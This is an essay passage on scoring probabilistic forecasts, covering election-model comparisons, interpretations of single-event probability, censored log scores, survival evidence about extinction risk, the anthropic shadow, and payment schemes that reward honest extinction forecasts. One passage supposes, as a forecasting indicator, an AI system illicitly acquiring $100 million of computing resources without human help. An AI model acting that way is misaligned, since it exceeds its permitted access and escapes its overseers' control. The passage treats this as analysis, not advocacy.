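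Grimmer and colleagues then scored probabilities. They assumed that the favourite has an 89% chance of winning every election, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020, and that a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 89% each time. This forecaster needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of having a better score than a rival who always says 50%. The forecaster needs 51 elections (204 years) against a rival who says 75%, and 647 elections (2,588 years) against one who says 85%.

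The figure of 2,588 years applies only to the Brier score. The study reports the same results for average absolute error, but this can't be correct. Absolute error is one minus the linear score, so it rewards exaggeration. The higher of two forecasts for the favourite scores better whenever the favourite wins more than half of the elections. After only three elections, the 89% forecaster would have a 97% chance of leading the 85% rival, but someone who always said 100% would have the same chance of leading the 89% forecaster.

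The log score does no better than the Brier score at separating the 89% forecaster from the 85% rival. When forecasts never change, the two scores differ only in how often the favourite must win for the forecasters to tie. The 89% forecaster leads if the favourite wins more than 87% of the elections under the Brier score, or more than about 87.1% under the log score. Because the log score's threshold is slightly harder to pass, the sample-size formula used earlier for rare events gives about 720 elections, or nearly 2,900 years, compared with about 660 elections for the Brier score. If the rival says 93% instead, the log score needs fewer elections than the Brier score, about 580 against 660.

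The wait is long because the two forecasts are similar. Each election favours the better forecaster by an average of only 0.0068 nats, so ten elections typically move even odds to about 1.07 to 1. A reader who uses Bayes' rule instead of the 95% standard would still need an average of about 340 elections to reach odds of 10 to 1.

Each election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, which might seem to multiply the evidence by 51. But errors in different states tend to go together, because the same kind of voter may be missing from polls everywhere. From the formula that Grimmer and colleagues give for the simplest case, if a forecaster's successes in any two states have correlation ρ, then n states provide as much information about accuracy as

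n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent contests. With a correlation of 0.2, the 51 contests are worth 4.6 independent ones. Adding counties could never raise this above five.

To make this more realistic, they treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, including its correlations between states, as the truth and simulated 4,000 years of elections. On state-level Brier scores, it took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to distinguish the true model from four competing forecasts. For forecasts of the national electoral vote, judged by absolute error, it took 176 years to distinguish the true model from the betting site PredictIt's forecasts and more than 4,000 years from *The Economist*'s. Scoring state results shortens the wait, but a forecaster can do better across the states and worse on the presidency, because an easy state counts as much in the average as a decisive one.

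In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Gelman, a statistician who works on *The Economist*'s model, agrees that there are too few elections to choose between reasonable forecasts. But he objects to the comparison with coin flips because it includes only who won, while forecasters also predict the margin, and he says it would have been ridiculous to treat the landslides of 1984 or 1996 as coin flips. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight similarly suggested grading forecasters by their distance from the actual vote share. Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would take 48 years to distinguish even someone who calls 85% of elections correctly from someone flipping a coin, but that calculation also uses only who won.

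The log score can take the margin of victory into account, and doing so supports Gelman on landslides. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to get 59% of the vote and another expects 50%, both with bell curves that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the candidate gets 59% and we record only the winner, the first forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability that the second did. If we record the vote share, the first gave it 90 times the probability density. Had the second forecaster been less confident, with a standard deviation of 6 points, that ratio would have been about 6 to 1. Still, a single event can provide much more evidence when its outcome is a quantity and the forecasts are far apart.

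Margins help less when forecasts are close. If the 89% and 85% forecasters both use bell curves of the same width for the vote share, using margins shortens the wait from about 720 elections to about 300, which is still 1,200 years. Gelman and the forecasting critics who wrote the study therefore agree on the comparison that matters most to readers, between one serious forecast and another. The study appears to still be a working paper, as Stanford University's profile page *Justin Ryan Grimmer* lists no journal version.

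### Does a single event have a probability?

Some theorists would reject the question of whether 20% was the right number for Greece. Richard von Mises, a founder of the frequency theory of probability, said that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us" (quoted in *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability*, 2024). On this view, a probability is the frequency of an outcome in a long series, so an insurer can speak of the death rate among 50-year-olds but not of one customer's chance of dying.

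The philosopher Karl Popper worked on the frequency theory but gave it up because he wanted to say that a particular atom has some probability of decaying in the next hour. He proposed that probabilities are propensities, or physical tendencies, of the conditions that produce an event. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) argues that this theory still needs repetition. Physicists can assign one atom a probability of decaying only if they can measure many such atoms, and propensity theorists usually define a propensity by the frequency that the conditions would produce if repeated.

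A related objection is the reference-class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) describes an example from the logician John Venn, who asked for the probability that John Smith, aged 50, will die at 61. Smith belongs to many groups with different death rates, and nothing about him settles which one to use. Similarly, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has said that one could treat Greece's exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Julia and Karl might both have counted correctly and still disagreed because they used different groups.

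These objections apply to the idea that an event has one correct probability. The log score doesn't require that idea, because we can compare Julia with Karl using only their forecasts and the outcome. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also argued that the reference-class problem affects every interpretation of probability, so frequentists can't treat it as a problem only for personal probabilities.

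Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts this and concludes that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and calculates a number from them. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, they presumably used the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors could have chosen other features. Even roulette probabilities depend on which features the method leaves out. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel's outcomes better than the usual assumption of equal chances, and they used it successfully in casinos.

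The strongest practical case for giving probabilities to one-off events comes from how people use them. Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, points out that everyone accepts statements such as "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050". If such statements are acceptable, a percentage is just a more precise way to make them, and a space agency may need to know whether "unlikely" means 5% or 25%. A percentage doesn't imply detailed knowledge either, since someone can say 50% both for a coin they know to be fair and for one they suspect is biased without knowing which way.

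Alexander also says that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should give it a probability of 50%. This is less convincing, because the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who listed "destroyed by AI", "destroyed by something else" and "not destroyed" could just as well say one third. But Alexander's argument doesn't need this claim, since he thinks people do know relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

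Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, largely agree with Alexander about the principle. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can use records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. They have no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%.

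Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments owe citizens a justification before imposing burdens on them, and that a bare number doesn't provide one. This seems right as a standard for using forecasts in policy, but a forecast doesn't need a justification to be scored. Karl's 2% for Greece would have earned a log score even if it had been a guess he couldn't explain.

*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay on the same forecasts, argues more broadly that a 30% chance of catastrophe has no empirical content because no outcome would show it to be wrong. But no outcome would show a 30% chance of rain on a particular Tuesday to be wrong either, though rain or its absence would change how that forecast compares with its rivals. The difference is that the rain forecaster will go on to make more forecasts of the same kind.

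### Pooling different questions

Forecasters of one-off events can also make many forecasts, each about a different event. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who might say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. That president's first term happens only once, but about 17% of all the events to which the group gives a 17% chance happen. An oil trader who needs to allow for an impeachment would do better in the long run with the group's numbers than with random ones.

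Log scores are simple to pool because they can be added across unrelated questions. Suppose Julia and Karl answer twelve such questions, about a coup, a merger, a rocket launch and so on, and each time Julia says 20% and Karl says 2%.

| Events that happen, out of 12 | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 to 1 for Karl |
| 1 | 1.07 to 1 for Julia |
| 2 | 13 to 1 for Julia |
| 3 | 161 to 1 for Julia |

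None of the twelve events has to recur, but the calculation assumes that they are independent, or that Julia and Karl know the earlier outcomes when they make each new forecast. If they make all twelve forecasts in advance and several of the events depend on the same development, such as a world recession, the table overstates the evidence, just as counting 51 state results separately would.

Under Höltgen's definition, which suits a mixed record, a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. For example, forecasts of ten different events with probabilities that total 3 are calibrated if three of the events happen, even if no two probabilities are the same. Höltgen argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict such totals. If the same amount of money is at stake on each event, a forecaster who is calibrated on the set can predict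 their total winnings without knowing which events will happen.

When the stakes differ, forecasters need to be calibrated on each group of events with similar stakes, because an error on one large bet can outweigh good results on many small ones. A pooled record is therefore limited evidence about forecasts of extinction. Hardly anything else has comparable stakes, so extinction would be nearly alone in its group, which would have too few events to assess calibration.

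A pooled record may also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never says less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting the difference would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that overestimates of small risks are undetectable in practice.

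Their estimate is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and most of the variation in their scores comes from differences between those questions. If both answer the same questions, about 140,000 give the better forecaster a 95% chance of leading on the log score, and about 100,000 do so on the Brier score. Only about one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the forecasters agree on all the others. A tournament of only these unlikely events would need about 1,400 questions for the log score. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone says 1% for 300 unrelated events that each have a chance of 1 in a million, and none happens, the evidence against the 1% forecasts is about 20 to 1. Organisers could run such a tournament, although its questions would still be about events other than extinction.

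### Does skill carry over?

The *Not Even Wrong* essay accepts that superforecasters can be calibrated, but points out that they showed this on questions with short deadlines, similar past events and regular feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would take this seriously, because they wouldn't expect skill at forecasting elections to extend to aliens.

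We can put a limit on how much a record should count in such a case. Suppose that Julia's record on ordinary questions is so much better than Karl's that nobody doubts she is the better forecaster there. A reader thinks there is a probability t that this advantage carries over to some unprecedented question, and that if it doesn't, either of them is equally likely to have the better forecast. The reader's trust in Julia on the new question is then t + (1 − t)/2, which gives odds of

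(1 + t) / (1 − t).

If t is 50%, the odds are 3 to 1. If t is 10%, they are 1.2 to 1, the same as the movement towards Karl when Greece kept the euro. However many ordinary questions Julia answers, the odds can't rise above the limit set by t. Only evidence about t, such as a good record on questions that resemble the new one more closely, can raise them further.

This calculation is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Defenders of pooling can argue that t is seldom zero, since habits such as looking for base rates and considering opposing arguments are useful almost everywhere. Critics can argue that t is small for extinction. Neither side can determine t from the pooled record alone.

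The 2022 tournament provides some evidence, because its 169 participants forecast both short-term events and long-term threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

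This shows only that the more accurate participants didn't lean towards high or low long-term estimates, so readers can't use the short-term scores to choose between the optimists and the pessimists. The specialists and the superforecasters had almost the same overall accuracy, so the scores don't help readers choose between those groups either. The result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are good.

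Their results differed by subject. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%. That single event favours the specialists by 3.7 to 1. The superforecasters came closer on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. They had expected $4.50, and the specialists $3.50. If the more accurate group can differ between two technologies in the same tournament, it is harder to justify using either result to judge the groups' forecasts of human extinction.

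A direct test of whether forecasting skill carries over from ordinary questions to unprecedented ones would compare people's scores on both. Someone could eventually make that comparison for a first crewed Mars landing or a first exit from the euro, but nobody could make it after human extinction.

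## How can a forecast of when humanity will end be scored today?

A forecast of when humanity will end can be scored while people are still alive, because it implies a probability that humanity will survive to any particular date. Someone who gives extinction a 90% chance by the end of 2035 gives survival into 2036 a 10% chance. If people are still here in 2036, the forecast can be scored on that 10%.

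A complete timing forecast is a probability distribution over dates, and it can include some probability of "never". The density f(t) is the probability per year at time t, so a forecast that spreads 20% evenly over ten years has a density of 0.02 throughout those years. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet.

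Suppose Ruth thinks the hazard rate for human extinction is 1% per year. She gives extinction in the first year a 1% chance but extinction in the hundredth year only a 0.37% chance, because humanity would have to survive the first 99 years. She gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving ten years and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred.

On an evaluation date c, the log score of a timing forecast is

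ln f(t) if the event happened at time t, before c, and ln S(c) if it has not happened by c.

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the event has not happened by the date of evaluation, so this is the censored log score. Until the event happens, the score can be added up year by year. Surviving to year ten means surviving each year in turn, so ln S(10) is the sum of ln(1 − hazard rate) over the ten years. Ruth loses about 0.01 nats for every year that humanity survives, and anyone can update her score each January.

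If the event has happened, the score can be above zero, because a density can be greater than 1. A forecaster who spread 90% evenly over the month in which it happened had a density of 10.8 per year, which scores 2.38. Measuring time in days instead of years would lower every forecaster's score for that event by 5.9.

### Why the forecaster should still be honest

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, prove that this rule is proper up to the evaluation date. They treat every date after the evaluation as one outcome, "not yet", so the timing forecast becomes an ordinary forecast whose outcome is known on the evaluation date. The usual log score is strictly proper for that forecast and gives exactly the formula above.

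For example, a forecaster might believe that an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first decade, a 20% chance in the second, and a 70% chance of happening later or never. The forecast is scored after twenty years, based only on whether the event happened in the first decade, the second, or neither. Reporting these beliefs gives an expected score of −0.80, while reporting 20%, 20% and 60% gives −0.84. The forecaster can divide the 70% between "later" and "never" in any way without changing the score, so the rule gives no incentive to report that division honestly or to misreport it.

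If the organisers score only events that have already happened, they recreate the forecaster's dilemma. The same forecaster would then do best by reporting 33% for the first decade, 67% for the second and 0% for any later date.

Economists encountered this problem when they compared forecasts of large financial losses. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) compares a bell curve forecast of daily returns with a forecast that has the same variance but fatter tails. The fat-tailed forecast has the higher density at every return more than about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. If a bank scores only the days with losses that large, the fat-tailed forecast gets the better score on every one of them, even if returns follow the bell curve exactly.

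They proposed two remedies. One scores a forecast only when the outcome falls in the region of interest, and uses the density conditional on its falling there. Forecasters then can't gain by putting more probability in the region, but the score also doesn't reflect how much they put there. A forecast that spread a 1% chance of extinction evenly over the next decade would get the same score as one that spread 90%. The other remedy, the censored log score, also counts the days without large losses, and it did better in all their simulations. It also ranked the fully informed forecaster first again in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. For timing forecasts, the region of interest is the period up to the evaluation date.

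The difference between two forecasts' censored log scores is still the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the likelihoods computed for the incomplete observation. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that a test based on the censored log score corresponds to Neyman and Pearson's likelihood ratio test.

The evaluation date doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) study cases with random evaluation dates, such as when patients leave a medical study at different times. Their censored versions of the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score then require an estimate of how likely each case was to remain under observation, but the log score keeps the same simple formula. All of these scores assume that the evaluation date carries no information about the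 event beyond what the forecasters already know. That assumption would fail if, for example, a forecasting site tended to close its questions when disaster looked near.

### Five forecasters of product failures

Taggart and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated products with an average life of six months. Each product's life is the sum of three random periods, which average three, two and one months. Among the forecasters, Lucy knows only the overall distribution of lifetimes. Muli also knows the length of each product's first period. Hannah, Penny and Omar know the lengths of the first two and forecast only the last. Hannah correctly expects it to average one month, while Penny expects half a month and Omar expects three months.

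After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. The table gives the average continuous ranked probability score for those products alone, and the censored log scores for all 10,000 products at two later dates.

| Forecaster | Failures within 4 months only (lower is better) | Censored log score, 6 months (higher is better) | Censored log score, 12 months (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
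| Lucy | 1.749 | −1.475 | −2.243 |
| Muli | 0.841 | −1.140 | −1.827 |
| Hannah | 0.315 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| Penny | 0.237 | −0.711 | −1.260 |
| Omar | 1.127 | −0.786 | −1.397 |

Hannah should come first, because she knows at least as much as anyone else and makes no mistakes. She comes first under the censored log score, but Penny the pessimist beats her when only the failures are scored. Products that fail early tend to have a short last period. Among products that fail within four months, that period averages about half a month, which is what Penny expects for every product.

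This does not depend on the choice of score. If only the failures count, the expected log scores after four months, calculated from the same set-up, are −0.34 for Penny and −0.52 for Hannah, so Penny is ahead. If the surviving products count too, Hannah is ahead, with −0.21 to Penny's −0.28.

A rule that includes the survivors can still score forecasts badly if it treats them inconsistently with the failed products. The survival-CRPS, which other researchers proposed in 2020, uses the whole forecast for a product that has failed, but only the part up to the evaluation date for one that has not. After two months, it also ranked Penny above Hannah.

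A date given as a single number is harder to score. Taggart and colleagues prove that until the event has happened in every case, no scoring rule can reliably encourage people to report the average date they expect. Two forecasts can be identical up to the evaluation date but have different averages because they differ afterwards, and the observations can't separate them. For extinction, any probability on "never" also makes the average date infinite. Median dates can be scored, but an evaluation in 2036 would give medians of 2040 and 2500 the same score.

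Forecasters already use such methods for events that usually don't happen. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would reach flood level within the next seven days. On more than 81% of occasions, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time. A censored version of the continuous ranked probability score still showed that one system was better, but the comparison used 665 sets of forecasts.

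### What survival shows about extinction forecasts

There is only one humanity, and it has not gone extinct. Each forecaster's score today is therefore the logarithm of the probability they gave to humanity surviving until now. Suppose Ruth puts the hazard rate at 1% a year and Simon puts it at 0.1%. Tessa gives extinction a 90% chance in the next ten years and no chance afterwards. Victor gives it no chance for fifty years, then a 90% chance in the ten years after that.

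| Forecaster | Log score if humanity survives 10 years | Log score if humanity survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 1% a year | −0.10 | −1.01 |
| Simon, 0.1% a year | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Tessa, 90% within ten years | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Victor, 90% in years 51 to 60 | 0 | −2.30 |

Ruth's and Simon's scores differ by only 0.09 nats after ten years, a likelihood ratio of 1.09 to 1 in Simon's favor. A reader who had trusted them equally would put 52% of their trust in Simon. After a hundred years, the difference is 0.9 nats, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, and Simon has 71%. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 254 years of survival. If the rates in dispute were 0.1% and 0.01%, that would take more than 2,500 years.

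Tessa's forecast is much easier to test. If humanity survives to the deadline, she loses 2.3 nats and Simon leads her by 9.9 to 1. If her hazard rate was constant over the decade, half of this loss comes in the first five years, so readers can begin to trust her less before the deadline. If she then forecasts another 90% chance for the following decade, her old score still counts. A second failure would bring her total to −4.6 nats, putting her behind someone who saw no risk in either decade by about 100 to 1. Keeping this total requires a record of the original forecasts, since a forecaster who quietly replaces an old date with a new one seems never to have been wrong.

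Victor has the best score after ten years, although he thinks extinction within sixty years is very likely. His lead over Tessa is good evidence that he was right about the first decade, but it is not evidence for or against his forecast for the sixth. Someone who sees no risk would have the same score as Victor until year fifty. Survival is therefore strong evidence against confident forecasts of an early end, but it provides little evidence about risks that are low or still to come.

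Humanity's survival hardly tests most published forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 lay between 0.25% and 12%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, a forecast of 0.25% will beat one of 12% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

Survival is strong evidence about low extinction rates if the record is long enough. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, works through an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who used the 200,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed. With a constant rate of μ extinctions a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so the log score is −μt. A rate of 7 in 100,000 a year scores −14 and a rate of 1 in 100 million scores −0.002, so the record favours the lower rate by more than a million to one.

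That result limits the risk from causes that have been present all along, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but not the risk from recent inventions. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and surviving those years favours an annual hazard rate of 0.1% over one of 1% by about 2 to 1.

### Rival theories that predict the same history

Victor's case is the basis of a wider objection. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, argues that theories about an unprecedented catastrophe can disagree completely about the danger and still predict the same events until it happens. Each further year without a catastrophe then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so people keep their original opinions. The essay calls this "evidential screening" and contrasts it with asteroids, where astronomers can learn about a possible collision by measuring orbits.

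Its main example is AI. On one view, building an AI more capable than people is like a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die, while on another it is like an approaching asteroid. The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle which view is right.

This is right about theories that give the same chance of survival up to the present. But the essay assumes, without showing, that the likelihood ratio also stays near 1 in real disagreements about extinction. If one theory implies a 1% annual hazard rate and the other 0.1%, a thousand years of survival favours the lower rate by about 8,500 to 1. The essay's claim holds only if the pessimistic theory gives almost no chance of catastrophe over those thousand years, and people who fear AI seldom expect that. Over ten years, though, the ratio is close to 1 even for Ruth and Simon, so the essay's practical conclusion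 is sound for many forecasts people care about now.

The essay also says that other evidence may not bring the two sides' forecasts closer. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One side sees this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and raises its estimate of the danger. The other expects the shock to lead to regulation, and lowers its estimate. Their forecasts of extinction are now further apart, but we can still compare their theories. If one side had given such a discovery a 60% chance and the other 20%, the discovery favours the first side's theory by 3 to 1, however each side then revises its forecast of extinction.

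The essay proposes that forecasters identify events that would have to come before the catastrophe and agree in advance on how each would change their estimates. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help. Suppose two forecasters agree that extinction from AI by 2100 would require this to happen by 2040, and that extinction would then have a 20% chance of following. One gives the acquisition a 50% chance and so puts extinction at 10%. The other gives it 5% and so puts extinction at 1%. If the acquisition happens by 2040, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 1.9 to 1. Either way, they learn much more by 2040 than they could from survival alone.

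This works only for the part of the disagreement that concerns the earlier event. If both forecasters give that event a 50% chance, but one puts the chance that extinction would follow at 20% and the other at 2%, a reader learns nothing about which of them to trust when the event happens.

Scoring also depends on how the catastrophe is defined. Many writers are concerned with any permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as extinction or a collapse from which people never recover. The essay points out that no finite history can show that a loss is permanent, because recovery might still come later. To compute the censored log score, an evaluator must know whether the event has happened yet. This is clear enough for extinction, but it could remain unclear for thousands of years after a collapse.

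### The anthropic shadow

Another objection is that people could only ever have observed their own survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleading about disasters that could have killed everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters missing from the record because nobody would have been left to find traces of them.

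In their simplest example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Humanity then has a 50% chance of surviving the period without an eruption and a 5% chance of surviving it with one. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in their past in one of eleven cases (0.05/0.55), although the real chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. If so, Ruth and Simon's scores would be meaningless, because any evaluator was bound to find humanity alive.

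A patient facing an operation is in a similar position. One doctor says the operation has a 90% chance of killing her and another says 1%. She can only observe the outcome if she survives, but if she wakes up, she still has good reason to trust the second doctor more.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 inhabited worlds, half with a 90% chance of extinction in the next decade and half with a 1% chance. On average, 50 of the dangerous worlds and 495 of the safer ones survive. About 91% of the surviving worlds are therefore safer ones, so survivors who put their chance of living in a safer world at 91% are well calibrated.

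Thomas replies that the strength of evidence depends on how probable each hypothesis made it, not on whether a person could have had different evidence. He considers someone who uses a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally her catch is little evidence about whether the pond contains smaller fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are themselves evidence that there are no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone can't determine what she should conclude.

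He then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and studies Earth's history. Jill's existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, so she could have found a dead planet. Finding a living one is therefore ordinary evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything that Jill knows about the history of both planets, including that they both exist. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given everything else they know, the rate of eruptions doesn't affect how likely this is, so they should reach the same estimate of that rate.

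Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but says it leaves out half the evidence. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and shows one eruption, which humanity survived. The two hypotheses to compare are that the chance of an eruption per period is one in eleven and that it is one in two.

- Surviving all eleven periods favours the lower chance by 281 to 1, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone.
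- Given survival, a record with only one eruption favours the higher chance by 3.9 to 1, because survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions.

Together, these effects favour the lower chance by 72 to 1. A coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses gives the same ratio in favour of a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a one-in-two chance. Ćirković and colleagues consider only the second effect. Thomas considers this base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

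The same mistake would give every extinction forecaster a score of zero. If we condition each forecast on humanity having survived, its probability of survival becomes 100%, so Ruth, Simon and Tessa would all score ln 1 = 0. But Tessa had said that survival was unlikely, and conditioning on survival discards the only observation that tests her forecast.

Thomas's argument depends on the disputed principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are. On some other views, they should do this from an imagined starting point at which they don't yet know which person they are. Learning who they are is then evidence for worlds with fewer people, since any particular identity is likelier in a small population, and this can raise the estimated risk of extinction. These views would change Jill's estimate as well as Jack's, although Jill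 could have observed a dead Earth. They therefore give reason to worry about how the number of people affects the evidence, but they don't support the claim that survival is uninformative because nobody could have observed anything else.

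## Can forecasters be rewarded for honesty about an event that leaves no one to pay them?

Survivors can use the censored log score to compare extinction forecasts fairly, but it may not make forecasters honest. The score is proper because someone who understates the risk expects a heavy penalty if extinction happens. Nobody would be left to impose or suffer that penalty, so forecasters who care only about scores they will live to see have no reason to consider it.

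Suppose someone believes that extinction has probability p and reports q. If the score counts only when people survive, they expect

(1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This expected score falls as q rises, whatever the value of p, so the best report is always zero. The forecaster's dilemma is the reverse case, in which forecasts are scored only when the event happens and forecasters gain by overstating the risk. Ruth gives extinction about a 10% chance over the next ten years. She expects a score of −0.09 if she reports 10% and 0 if she reports no risk. Tessa puts the chance at 90%, and she also does best by reporting zero.

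One active Metaculus user reported that some people had joked about betting low on questions about existential risk, since they would get no score if everyone died. Another thought that several of them weren't joking and cared more about feeling clever for gaming the system than about the consequences of inaccurate forecasts. Neither knew how common this was. The gain from lying is small for anyone who thinks the risk is low, but no reward for honesty offsets it.

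### Scoring only what survivors believe

A result by the philosopher Alexander Pruss may seem to contradict this. In *Epistemic utilities and death*, Pruss (2026) considers how to score a person's beliefs over a lifetime that could end at any moment. The score is zero if the person dies; otherwise, it is the score of the beliefs they hold by then, which take into account that they are alive. Pruss proved that this score is proper, after first suspecting that the randomness of death would make it improper.

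For example, suppose organisers ask Ruth whether malaria will be gone in ten years. She thinks the chance is 60% if humanity survives. If she reports r, her expected score is

0.9 × (0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r)).

The 0.9 is her probability of survival. It multiplies the expected score of every report equally, so it doesn't change which report is best, and she should say 60%. Organisers can therefore give forecasters a reason to answer honestly about anything that might happen if people survive, without having to pay anyone if they don't.

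The rule doesn't help with extinction itself, because it scores the belief Ruth holds after the ten years. If she has survived, she knows that extinction didn't happen and gives it a probability of zero, so her score is ln 1 = 0. Tessa's is the same. Pruss (2026) points out in a companion post, *Forward-looking scoring rules*, that scores of this kind are not strictly proper. Two people who disagree about what they will learn get the same score if they agree about everything else once they have learned it. Here, they will learn whether they are alive. The score therefore gives Ruth no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about the risk of extinction.

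### Paying forecasters in advance

Organisers can get round the problem by paying forecasters now whatever they would earn if extinction happened. Under the log score, that is ln q. Since ln q is negative, the organisers add a constant K, which is the same for every report and so doesn't affect which one is best. If humanity survives, they pay a further ln((1 − q)/q), which is the score for survival minus the score for extinction. A forecaster who believes the risk is p then expects

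K + ln q + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/q) = K + p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected log score plus a constant, so the best report is q = p. The same method works for any proper score if the forecaster receives the score for extinction in advance and settles the difference on survival.

Suppose the organisers pay $1,000 per nat, set K at 7, and accept no forecast below 0.1%, so that the advance payment is never negative. The table shows Ruth's payments if she believes the risk is 10%.

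| Ruth's report | Paid in advance | Paid on survival | Her expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $92 | $6,907 | $6,308 |
| 1% | $2,395 | $4,595 | $6,530 |
| 10% | $4,697 | $2,197 | $6,675 |
| 50% | $6,307 | $0 | $6,307 |
| 90% | $6,895 | −$2,197 | $4,917 |

Forecasters earn the most on average by reporting honestly, but the advantage is small when the risk is small. Simon, who believes the risk over ten years is 1%, would earn only $14 less on average by reporting 0.1%. Anyone who reports more than 50% has to give money back if humanity survives.

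The calculation assumes that forecasters want to maximise their expected money, trust the organisers to pay and can't affect the outcome. Its most doubtful assumption is that money is worth as much before the end as after. Suppose a dollar paid on survival is worth only d dollars today, because the forecaster has to wait for it. The best report is then

q = 1 − d(1 − p).

Waiting therefore has the same effect on the forecast as an extra risk of extinction. With real interest of 3% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth about 74 cents now, so Ruth's best report rises from 10% to 33%, and Simon's from 1% to 26%. The organisers can correct this by adding interest to the later payment, but they need to know the right rate very precisely. If they add 3% a year and Simon's own rate is 3.1%, his best report is still 2%, twice the probability he believes.

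This impatience already affects ordinary forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. A "yes" could earn points soon, but a "no" would take years to confirm, and the forecaster expected not to care about the points by then. Most adults alive today won't live to collect a reward for a forecast about 2100. Unless they value money for their heirs as highly as their own, d is close to zero and their best report is close to 100%.

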